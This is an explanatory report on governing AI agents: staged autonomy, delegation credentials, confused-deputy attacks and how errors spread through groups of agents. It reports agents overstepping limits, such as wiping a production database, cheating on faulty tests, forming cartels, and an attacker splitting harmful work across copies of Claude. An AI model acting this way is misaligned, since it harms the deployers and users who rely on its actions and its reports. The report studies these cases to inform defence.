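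The two approaches suit different kinds of mistake. An employee whose password reset failed will notice at once and complain. A plausible but wrong account of a customer's wealth could stay in the bank's files for years, and the customer may not want to correct it. OCBC therefore has more reason to check before it acts, though checking only helps if its reviewers read the drafts critically.

### Releasing an agent in stages

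A deployer can also start with tight limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates, as Singapore's GovTech did with its coding agents. While only its own staff could use them, GovTech set up central logging, tested its safeguards against attack, and tried out a way for agents to connect to approved outside tools from an isolated environment. When IMDA published its account in May 2026, GovTech was beginning a second phase, which extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech is adding connections to outside tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma.

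GovTech also found a way to reduce the number of approvals. Developers can now choose to run an agent in a sandbox on their own computer, where it can carry out some commands without asking each time. The sandbox limits what the agent can damage.

Utah has applied staged release to medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the pilot works. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the software chooses from eight topical medicines. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself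 and a physician reviews them weekly. After the 500th patient, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The early stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Checking a 10% sample after that will miss, on average, nine out of ten bad prescriptions. This may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much harder to justify for drugs with dangerous interactions.

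HealthDay describes Nolla's stages only by the number of patients. The Utah Department of Commerce sets a performance test for a different pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%, which allows at most nine. This test is better than a headcount because a system that performs badly does not advance just by treating more people.

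The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), objects to pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI should not practise medicine alone and that he doubts it can meet the standards expected of doctors. The argument for reducing review is mostly about cost. Nolla's app costs patients about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit, and paying a physician to review every case would use up much of the saving.

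Utah has also changed who is involved in these decisions. Its medical licensing board protested that the state had not consulted it about an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic. Utah kept that pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met the board before approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Two other companies with new pilots, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

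### Limits that loosen without a decision

Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding that the agent is ready. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) call this "authority creep" in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*. They draw on an article by R. Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute about agents in financial services that began by supporting human decisions. Their deployers gradually relaxed confirmation requirements and raised thresholds, until the agents had the powers of a high-risk system but only the oversight of a cautious pilot. Saxena writes that "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Joshi and colleagues regard authority creep as one of the two dominant failures in practice, but they rely on Saxena's account rather than a count of cases.

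The invoice agent shows how this could happen. In January the company lets the agent pay invoices under €500 without confirmation. About 40 a day qualify, so the agent can pay out up to €20,000 a day unchecked. In March a manager raises the limit to €2,000, just to clear a backlog. In May another department starts using the agent without changing the limit, and the number of qualifying invoices rises to 150 a day. The agent can now pay out up to €300,000 a day unchecked, 15 times as much as in January.

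Responsibility is hard to trace afterwards because separate teams look after the model, the infrastructure and the policy. Permissions can also accumulate through ordinary use. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. An advantage of permissions that expire is that limits tighten again unless somebody renews the permissions.

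Stability Solutions, which makes systems that record where data comes from, has employees check outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable, but its account in IMDA's framework includes no measure for deciding when to do so.

IMDA suggests treating a change in autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review. Joshi and colleagues would write the threshold into a formal policy that only a higher authority could alter, so that nobody could raise it by quietly changing the settings. Either measure would have made the manager in the example ask permission, but would not have caught the change involving the second department, because the limit stayed the same. The reviewer also needs to compare what the agent can do now with what the company originally approved.

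### How much autonomy agents have in practice

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools that work through the Model Context Protocol. Some only read or analyse data. Others, which Stein calls "action" tools, change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year.

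These figures measure action-space, not autonomy, since a person might approve every use of an action tool. They are also an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the tool packages, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. Many downloads may come from developers who are only experimenting. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents let them take only a few steps, typically no more than ten, before a person intervened.

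High-stakes uses were still limited in early 2026. Stein found that public medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Nolla's AI began prescribing eight months later.

Anthropic measured autonomy more directly. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from just under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

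Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder work needs more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The pattern may not extend beyond programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works.

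Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic classified the actions with its own model and found that it sometimes labelled actions as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

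Newer data show increased use but do not update these measures of autonomy. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the agent, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### When an agent deletes a database

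In a sample of a million actions, the 0.8% that were irreversible amount to about 8,000. One such action can cripple a company, as when the agent at PocketOS wiped the production database and its backups.

A careful risk assessment could have identified this danger without predicting what would trigger it. The agent had write access to a critical system, its mistakes could be irreversible, and it could also access the backups. PocketOS could have required approval for deletions or kept a backup that the agent could not access. The separate backup is the stronger protection because it still works if someone approves a deletion by mistake.

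PocketOS is not the only such case. Stein notes that agents in live use have mistakenly deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the damage to tools that allowed irreversible actions. A model that could only read and analyse could still have given bad advice, but a person would have had to act on it.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because, in Anthropic's summary, risk increases with autonomy. Feng and colleagues cite this argument and accept much of it. They note that small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes, and they think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

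They see two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. This is a good argument against a complete ban, because it shows that danger depends on what an agent can do as well as how autonomous it is. The other is a task so complex that human involvement would make the result worse. This exception is harder to accept, because people who cannot follow the work well enough to help may also be unable to tell when it has gone wrong, and so may not know when to use the off-switch.

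Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied, opposes rules that would make people approve every action. It argues that these would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This position supports fewer approvals but not full autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, since a user at their level 5 cannot redirect the agent at all. Letting an agent work for long periods while keeping the power to correct it could satisfy both Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues, although that power does little good if the agent can finish an irreversible action before anyone notices.

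## Passing authority from people to agents and from agent to agent

A limit on what an agent may do works only if other systems can apply it. When the invoice agent asks the bank to pay €4,200, the bank needs to know which agent is asking, whom it works for and how much that person has allowed it to spend. Companies have long used accounts, passwords and access rights to answer such questions for employees and ordinary software. These methods work less well for agents, because one agent may work for several people and may pass parts of its job to other agents.

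### How an agent shows what it may do

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which confirms who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. An agent needs both, and usually gets them in this order:

1. **Identity.** The company registers the agent under a name of its own and records who is responsible for it.
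2. **Credential.** The company's identity system gives the agent a credential, a piece of data to present with each request. A digital signature proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it.
3. **Scope.** The credential states what the agent may do, such as read the purchase ledger and pay approved suppliers up to €5,000.
4. **Expiry.** The credential stops working at a set time, so a forgotten or stolen one doesn't stay useful for long.
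5. **Revocation.** The company can cancel the credential earlier, for instance if someone takes over the agent.

The ledger or the bank checks the credential whenever the agent makes a request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, recommends splitting this check in two. A gateway intercepts the request, and a separate service decides whether company policy allows it. The company can then change a rule in one place instead of in every tool. The agent's model takes no part in the decision, so text planted in an invoice cannot override the policy.

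Scope has to cover more than access to data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. A company that controls only data access might stop the invoice agent from opening salary records but not from emailing the supplier list to a stranger.

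Much of the web already uses a standard called OAuth for this kind of permission. A traveller can let a calendar service read her airline itinerary without sharing her airline password. She logs in and agrees, and the service receives a token, a credential that works only for what she approved.

### Systems built for one person

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from a user's application to the service that holds the data. But an agent may work overnight and call three other agents. Developers who apply the standard unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or to give it a broad, permanent key.

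An agent that reuses the clerk's token is impersonating her. The ledger records its actions as hers, so an investigator cannot tell which of them changed a bank account number. South's paper recommends credentials that name both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, so that the log shows both.

Agents that serve several people raise a harder problem. Suppose a finance manager, who is allowed to see salaries, and a clerk, who is not, share a chat channel with an agent. If the agent has the combined permissions of everyone in the channel, the clerk can use it to find out her colleagues' pay. If it has only the permissions that all of them share, it cannot answer the manager's legitimate questions about salaries in that channel. The second option is safer and fits the paper's advice to match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. As of October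 2025, no widely used protocol supported shared agents of this kind.

Fixed permissions are also a poor fit for open-ended work. A deployer cannot list in advance every file that an agent investigating a fraud will need. Granting broad access at the start conflicts with least privilege, while having the agent ask each time could produce so many requests that users approve them without reading. An existing standard for out-of-band approval lets the agent send a request to the user's phone and carry on with other work until she answers, perhaps hours later, but it does not reduce the number of requests.

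Computer-use agents can bypass these controls altogether. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's browser sends no separate request that a gateway could check, and its activity on the site may look the same as a logged-in customer's.

### The intersection rule

The basic rule of delegation is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. IMDA applies this rule to the first handoff, so a person should not be able to give an agent permissions that the person lacks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, extends the rule to later handoffs, where an agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only as much of its authority as that part requires.

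The rule can be written as an intersection of sets. Let M be everything a manager may do, G₁ what she grants to an agent, and G₂ what that agent grants to a sub-agent. Then:

- the agent's authority is A = M ∩ G₁
- the sub-agent's authority is S = A ∩ G₂ = M ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". An intersection can remove permissions but never add them, so S always lies within A, and A within M. For spending limits, the intersection is the lower amount, and for time limits, the earlier deadline. If a manager with a $10,000 limit mistakenly grants an agent a $12,000 limit, the agent's limit is still $10,000.

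Like any fixed permission, an intersection that the system calculates only once can go out of date. The agent would keep its authority after the manager moved to another department. If the system recalculates the intersection for every action, the agent's authority shrinks when hers does.

### Five sub-agents and one budget

Suppose the manager, who may spend $10,000, asks an agent to organise a workshop and lets it spend up to $2,000 until Friday. The agent creates five sub-agents to arrange the room, catering, travel, printing and equipment, and lets each spend up to $500 by the same deadline. Every grant satisfies the intersection rule, because $500 is less than $2,000 and $2,000 is less than $10,000. But together the sub-agents may spend $2,500, which is $500 more than the manager allowed.

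The rule fails here because it compares each grant with the one above it but does not add up the grants made side by side. The agent could fix this by giving each sub-agent $400. That keeps the total at $2,000 and needs no further coordination, but no sub-agent could then pay the caterer's $450 bill, even if the printing cost nothing.

A shared budget is more flexible. The payment service tracks the total that all five have spent and allows a new payment only if the total stays within $2,000. It has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Suppose the sub-agents have spent $1,700, and two of them each request $300 at once. If the service checks both requests before recording either payment, it will approve both and the total will reach $2,300.

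The manager also needs a shared budget at her own level. If she gave six agents $2,000 each, all six could stay within their limits and together spend $12,000, which is more than she may spend herself.

The combined effect of several permissions to spend money is easy to check because the amounts can be added up. Permissions to read data are harder to check. Suppose one sub-agent may read staff names with employee numbers, and another may read employee numbers with salaries. An agent that receives both answers can work out what a named colleague earns, although neither sub-agent could do so alone. Tomašev and colleagues want companies to write permissions as code, so that software can test the combined effect of many permissions before the agents start work. Someone would still have to specify which combinations are unacceptable.

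### If the sub-agents share a credential

The agent might instead give all five sub-agents a copy of its own credential. If the payment service counts all spending under that credential together, the total cannot exceed $2,000, which is less than the five separate grants allowed. If the $2,000 limit applies to each payment, or if each sub-agent keeps its own count, five payments could use up the manager's entire $10,000.

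Sharing is a bad idea even with the safer way of counting. The travel sub-agent could spend the whole $2,000 on a single ticket. The log would attribute every payment to the main agent, so the manager could not see which sub-agent had made each one. If one sub-agent misbehaved, she could not cut it off without stopping the other four. An attacker who broke into just the weakest of the five would gain all of the main agent's permissions.

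### If the manager changes her mind

Suppose the sub-agents have spent $900 by Wednesday, when the manager cancels the workshop and withdraws her consent. If the payment service checks with the issuer before every payment that the grant is still valid, spending stops at once. Many services check only the credential's signature and expiry date, which is faster and works even when the issuer is offline. These services would keep accepting payments until Friday, so the sub-agents could spend another $1,100 under a shared budget, or $1,600 without one.

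Short-lived credentials are a compromise. If each one lasts five minutes and the agent has to renew it, the sub-agents can keep using the manager's authority for at most five minutes after she withdraws her consent. However, renewals add traffic to the issuer, and work stalls whenever the issuer is unavailable.

Withdrawing the main agent's credential may also leave the sub-agents' credentials valid, if the system has no record that they depend on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that revocation should pass automatically down the whole chain, and that a sudden fall in an agent's reputation score or suspected misuse should trigger it. South's paper adds that a company retiring an agent, or suspecting that someone has taken it over, should delete its identity from every connected system. An agent that loses one credential but keeps its identity might obtain another credential.

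These measures don't recover the $900. The room may already be booked and the deposit lost, so the company also needs to decide in advance who cancels half-finished arrangements.

### Singapore's provisions

IMDA acknowledges that identity systems have gaps here and offers its provisions as interim good practice. It recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a supervising agent, person or department that is accountable for it. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, since the same agent may do both. A central system should issue and track all agent identities so that the company can find and remove unused agents.

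IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable by default. An agent that needs more permissions should have a defined way to request them. When a person delegates authority to an agent, the company should record the delegation.

The non-transferable default can be reconciled with delegation to sub-agents, which IMDA treats as normal elsewhere in the framework, if "non-transferable" means that an agent may not hand over its own credential. The workshop agent would instead ask the central system for a new, narrower credential for each sub-agent, and the system would record the link between them. IMDA does not say this explicitly, but it allows an agent's identity to be linked to a supervising agent, so it evidently expects some agents to work under others. On this reading, the default rules out the shared credential but allows the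 five separate grants.

The provisions leave two gaps. IMDA's rule that an agent's authority should stay within its user's covers one person and one agent, and does not address the combined authority of grants made in parallel. Linking a sub-agent to a supervising agent identifies a responsible person only if someone can trace the links all the way up to that person.

### A payroll credential

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs a credential that covers only that month. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the government contribution rates, and the rules for expense claims, including which categories qualify and the daily maximum. It also caps the single bank transfer that pays everyone at total base salaries plus a margin.

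The agent never sees a salary, an identity number or a bank account. These stay in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that other software on the machine cannot read. The agent works with employee reference codes and receives only a general reason when something needs attention. Every action passes through the protected area, which checks it against the credential, blocks anything outside the credential's limits and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter.

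The ceiling on the transfer caps the total paid, as a shared budget would. If the credential limited only individual payments, many small errors could add up to a large loss. Because all the money leaves in one transfer, the hardware can check the total against a single number. The monthly expiry also prompts the director to review the limits regularly, though she could start signing each new credential without reading it.

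Terminal 3 says this design eliminates the risk of sensitive data leaking from the agent's context. That is plausible for data the agent never receives, but the company gives no test results. The credential also would not stop a false expense claim that falls within the limits, and a mistake in the director's own figures would pass every check.

### Testing who can learn what

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singaporean property company, has an internal agentic system that answers employees' questions about its business. The system can access information that many of its users are not allowed to see, so it has to apply each user's permissions to its answers. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether the system applied those permissions.

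Knovel used seven user accounts and four areas of the business (property, financial, commercial and hospitality), which gave 28 combinations to check. The testers logged in to an account with limited access and approached a forbidden subject gradually over several turns of conversation. For example, a tester whose account was cleared only for property might end up asking about a particular hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those from an account that was allowed to see the information, which helped them recognise a partial leak.

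They also tried to exploit the system's helpfulness by giving it partly correct versions of its hidden instructions and of the format it uses to call tools, to see whether it would correct the mistakes or fill in the blanks. An attacker could use such corrections to learn how the system works.

IMDA's summary describes the method but not the results, so other companies can use it as a model but not as evidence that CDL's controls work. The indirect questions are the most useful part to copy, because a system that blocks a direct request for the hotel's revenue might still reveal whether the hotel did better than last year. As described, the test covers one user at a time, so it would not show what happens when people with different permissions share an agent.

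### Proposals for longer chains

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind many "sign in with" buttons. Their scheme uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, specifies what the agent may do for the user and when that permission ends. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two, so a service can confirm that the user authorised this agent for this purpose.

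The user could write the limits in ordinary language, such as "allow access to everything about this project except the financial folders". A language model would turn this into a formal list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user would check before it took effect. Ordinary software can reliably enforce such a list, but not the original sentence. The weak point is the check, because the user may not notice that the model has misclassified a folder.

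The same method could work between agents. In the paper's example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its own limits. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation, such as read-only access to the 2025 transactions, limited to amounts and vendor names. The user or the first agent approves this before the accounting agent shares any data. If the agents belong to different organisations, the user still depends on the other organisation to enforce what its agent agreed to.

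The scheme weakens privacy because a company such as Google that confirms the user's identity could see which services her agents visit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a decentralised alternative in which people and agents hold their own identifiers and no single provider vouches for everyone. In its example, Alice signs a credential that lets one particular agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential expires automatically, and she can revoke it sooner. South and colleagues point out that decentralised credentials still need extra work to match the established systems for renewing and revoking tokens.

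For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens that each holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. An agent with access to a shared drive could give a sub-agent a version that opens only one folder, and only for reading. The sub-agent could narrow it again before passing it on. This would build the intersection rule into the credential, but it would not solve the workshop problem, because five tokens with a $500 limit each would contain no record of what had been spent using the other four.

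They also suggest controlling which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be competent to use a payment tool but a poor judge of which other agents should have access to it. Such an agent would need an outside verifier to approve the handoff.

Much less of this is in use than on paper:

| Mechanism | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 with the Model Context Protocol | Controls an agent's access to a tool server | In use; works best within one organisation |
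| Agent identity products from Microsoft, Okta and Alibaba | Let a company register, approve and audit its agents | On the market or being rolled out; Microsoft's and Okta's work poorly with other vendors' systems |
| AP2, a payment protocol | Lets a person sign an authorisation for an agent to spend up to a limit | Published; does not check whether the agent did the job |
| Extension of SCIM, a standard for managing staff accounts | Would create and delete agents' accounts as companies do for employees | Experimental draft |
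| Delegation tokens and tokens that can only be narrowed | Would prove who authorised an agent and restrict each handoff | Research proposals |

The Model Context Protocol had no authentication at first, and its developers added it after criticism from users. It still controls only an agent's access to a tool server. If the server then has to update a customer record held by another company, each developer has to arrange the server's access to that record. Tomašev and colleagues add that the protocol has no built-in way to limit a caller to part of a tool, such as its read-only functions.

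Standards for whole chains of delegation are less developed. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a standard way for a credential to describe the chain so that a service can validate it. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, was still at an early stage in April 2026. According to *AI Identity*, no standard then ready for general use let every service in a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. A company can get around this by running all its agents under one identity system, but that doesn't work when one of them delegates to someone else's agent.

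### Legitimate authority, wrongly used

A prompt injection on a supplier's web page could lead the catering sub-agent to buy $450 of gift cards. The purchase would pass every check and the money would be spent, because the sub-agent's credential is valid, its authority has not expired, the amount is below its limit and the shared budget has room.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. An attacker who lacks authority tricks someone who has it, the deputy, into acting for them. Narrowing the sub-agent's authority helps. If it could pay only approved caterers, it could not buy the gift cards. Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access to sensitive systems only when it is needed, for the length of the task, and with a person's approval where the stakes justify it. These measures limit what an agent can do if it is tricked, but an attacker can still trick it.

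The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 may be a very large example, but the evidence is incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attackers first took over one engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' computers. Nine days later, they used one engineer's stolen credentials to reach the service that approves withdrawals.

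The AI tool was a confused deputy if it had legitimate access to employees' computers and followed the attackers' instructions because they appeared to come from a colleague. But HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance did not say what the tool was or how the attackers used it. The tool may not have been an agent, and the attackers may have exploited an ordinary software flaw in it or used it only to look up information about colleagues.

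Experts have put different weight on the AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers it the new element in the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. He says the other steps, including the abuse of overly broad permissions, did not require language models. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi had seen no sign of AI in the theft, but he spoke before Binance disclosed the tool's role. He pointed instead to Binance's own systems, which had signed the withdrawals although no secret keys had leaked.

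The signing service is therefore a clearer case of a confused deputy than the AI tool. It had authority to move customers' money and used it for the attackers. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). One of those engineers had kept a token on his computer that let its holder install software on the company's systems. A token that expired after each use would have given the attackers less to steal, but they controlled his computer and could have waited for him to request the next one.

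## How errors and misconduct spread between agents

A company can give every agent the right permissions and still lose money because one agent acts on another's mistake. If the agent that reads invoices records €420 as €4,200, the payment agent may transfer the larger sum using a valid credential and without exceeding its limit. The spread of an error or misconduct from one step or agent to later ones is called a *cascade*. Cascades are more likely when tasks are longer and agents rely more on each other.

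### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent has a task with 20 steps, gets each step right 97% of the time, and spoils the result if it fails at any step. If the failures are independent, the agent would get the whole task right only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

A checker that catches and corrects 80% of the errors lowers the error rate per step from 3% to 0.6%. The chance of success is then 0.994²⁰, or about 89%, provided the checker never spoils correct work.

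Real steps are rarely independent, and this can move the figure in either direction. Suppose every failure comes from an outdated supplier list, and whenever it causes one step to fail, all 20 fail. Each step still succeeds 97% of the time, but 97% of runs are perfect and the other 3% are wrong from start to finish. More often, an early error makes later ones more likely. In an example from IMDA, an agent in a supply chain invents a stock level, and later steps order far too much or too little. The later agents may do their own jobs perfectly, so tests with correct inputs would not reveal the problem.

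The checker's 80% catch rate also depends on its being independent of the agent. A checker built on the same model may misread the same ambiguous date or trust the same false document. If it caught only 30% of the agent's errors, the error rate per step would be 2.1% and the task would succeed about 65% of the time. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* therefore recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

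### Risks that belong to the group

IMDA lists five risks that are particularly relevant to systems of many agents. The examples of conflict and collusion below are its own.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | A clerk asks two agents to "clear" an invoice. One pays it and the other deletes it. |
| **Conflict** | A customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. |
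| **Collusion** | Pricing agents at competing companies observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to. |
| **Uncontrolled growth in numbers ("agent sprawl")** | Each department sets up its own invoice agent, and a forgotten one keeps paying from an old supplier list. |
| **Emergent behaviour** | Two agents each "correct" the other's ledger entry, which changes back and forth all night. |

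Some of these problems have already appeared in experiments. Anderson describes one in which Anthropic put several agents to work on the same codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. In a simulated business competition, Anthropic's models formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training meant to improve the models' business skills and resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without it.

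Testing each agent alone may not reveal such problems. IMDA, citing the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, explains that agents do not always respond in the same way, so the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when they interact. If each of five agents might respond to an input in ten ways, a tester checking one agent at a time has only 50 responses to examine, but together the agents can produce 100,000 combinations. A dangerous combination may contain no response that looks wrong by itself.

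Anderson makes the related point that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. In 2025, a hacking group split a cyber espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Anthropic's Claude. Each copy could refuse every openly harmful request and still contribute to the attack.

### A map of dependencies

One way to prepare for a cascade is to record which agents depend on which. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks keep their list of agents as a graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. For the invoice team, the arrows run from the reading agent to the matching agent and on to the payment agent.

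When an agent fails a test of its behaviour, the system follows the arrows from that agent and blocks every agent they lead to. A failure in the reading agent would block the other two, while a failure in the payment agent would block neither. The system also adds penalty points to each blocked agent's risk score, 15 for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. The points show staff how deep in the cascade an agent is, but the system does not use them to decide whether to block it. If it did, it might block an agent with dangerous powers even when everything upstream was working.

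Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a bank with 17 agents and 15 links between them, and forced the agent that executes trades to fail. The system blocked six other agents and left ten running. One of the six, which issues alerts when trades breach a limit, received data from one sound agent and one blocked agent. The system therefore blocked it too and gave it 20 penalty points, 15 for the failed trading agent and 5 for the blocked agent in between.

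The number six follows from the blocking rule and the layout of the graph, as the paper proves. The simulation ran no language model and tracked no real errors, so it shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that real errors follow the graph's arrows or that blocking reduces harm. The method also assumes that the graph has no loops. If two agents pass work back and forth, the graph has to represent each round separately, up to a fixed maximum. The method also relies on companies to declare every dependency, so it would miss a shared folder that nobody had recorded.

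Blocking also has a drawback, because two of the six blocked agents monitor the bank's trading limits. The bank would lose both just when its trading agent had failed, and someone would still have to watch the positions that agent had already opened.

### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared single agents with four kinds of agent group. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. They kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same throughout.

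| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| **Independent** | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without checking them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| **Decentralised** | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| **Centralised** | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 4.4 |
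| **Hybrid** | A coordinator checks the work, and agents also message each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues' amplification figure of 17 in the last column instead estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why the two measures must differ. If several agents each do one part of a job, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the number of agents times the chance for a single agent. A group of four could therefore fail at most four times as often. Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the groups.

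The type of task made more difference. On financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, centralised groups did 81% better than a single agent. They did 50% worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. One group assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly. Paying an invoice is closer to the Minecraft task, so a company that splits it among agents should have a reason, such as denying the agent that reads emails access to the bank account. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

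Connections between agents can also make an error seem better supported than it is. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and measured what share of the group adopted it. In chains, the statement spread one agent at a time. In more connected groups, agents could receive it from several others, and each repetition made them more likely to accept it. Suppose each repetition has a 20% chance of convincing an agent. After three repetitions, the chance that the agent is convinced is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even though all three came from the same error. A vote among agents is therefore much weaker evidence if they have read each other's work.

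### Agents that copy cheating

Agents can pass on misconduct as well as mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and registered the designs and predictions in advance.

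Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that only a wrong answer could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or tailor their code to them, and told any agent that could not complete the task to stop and explain why. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected".

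Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Of those that saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

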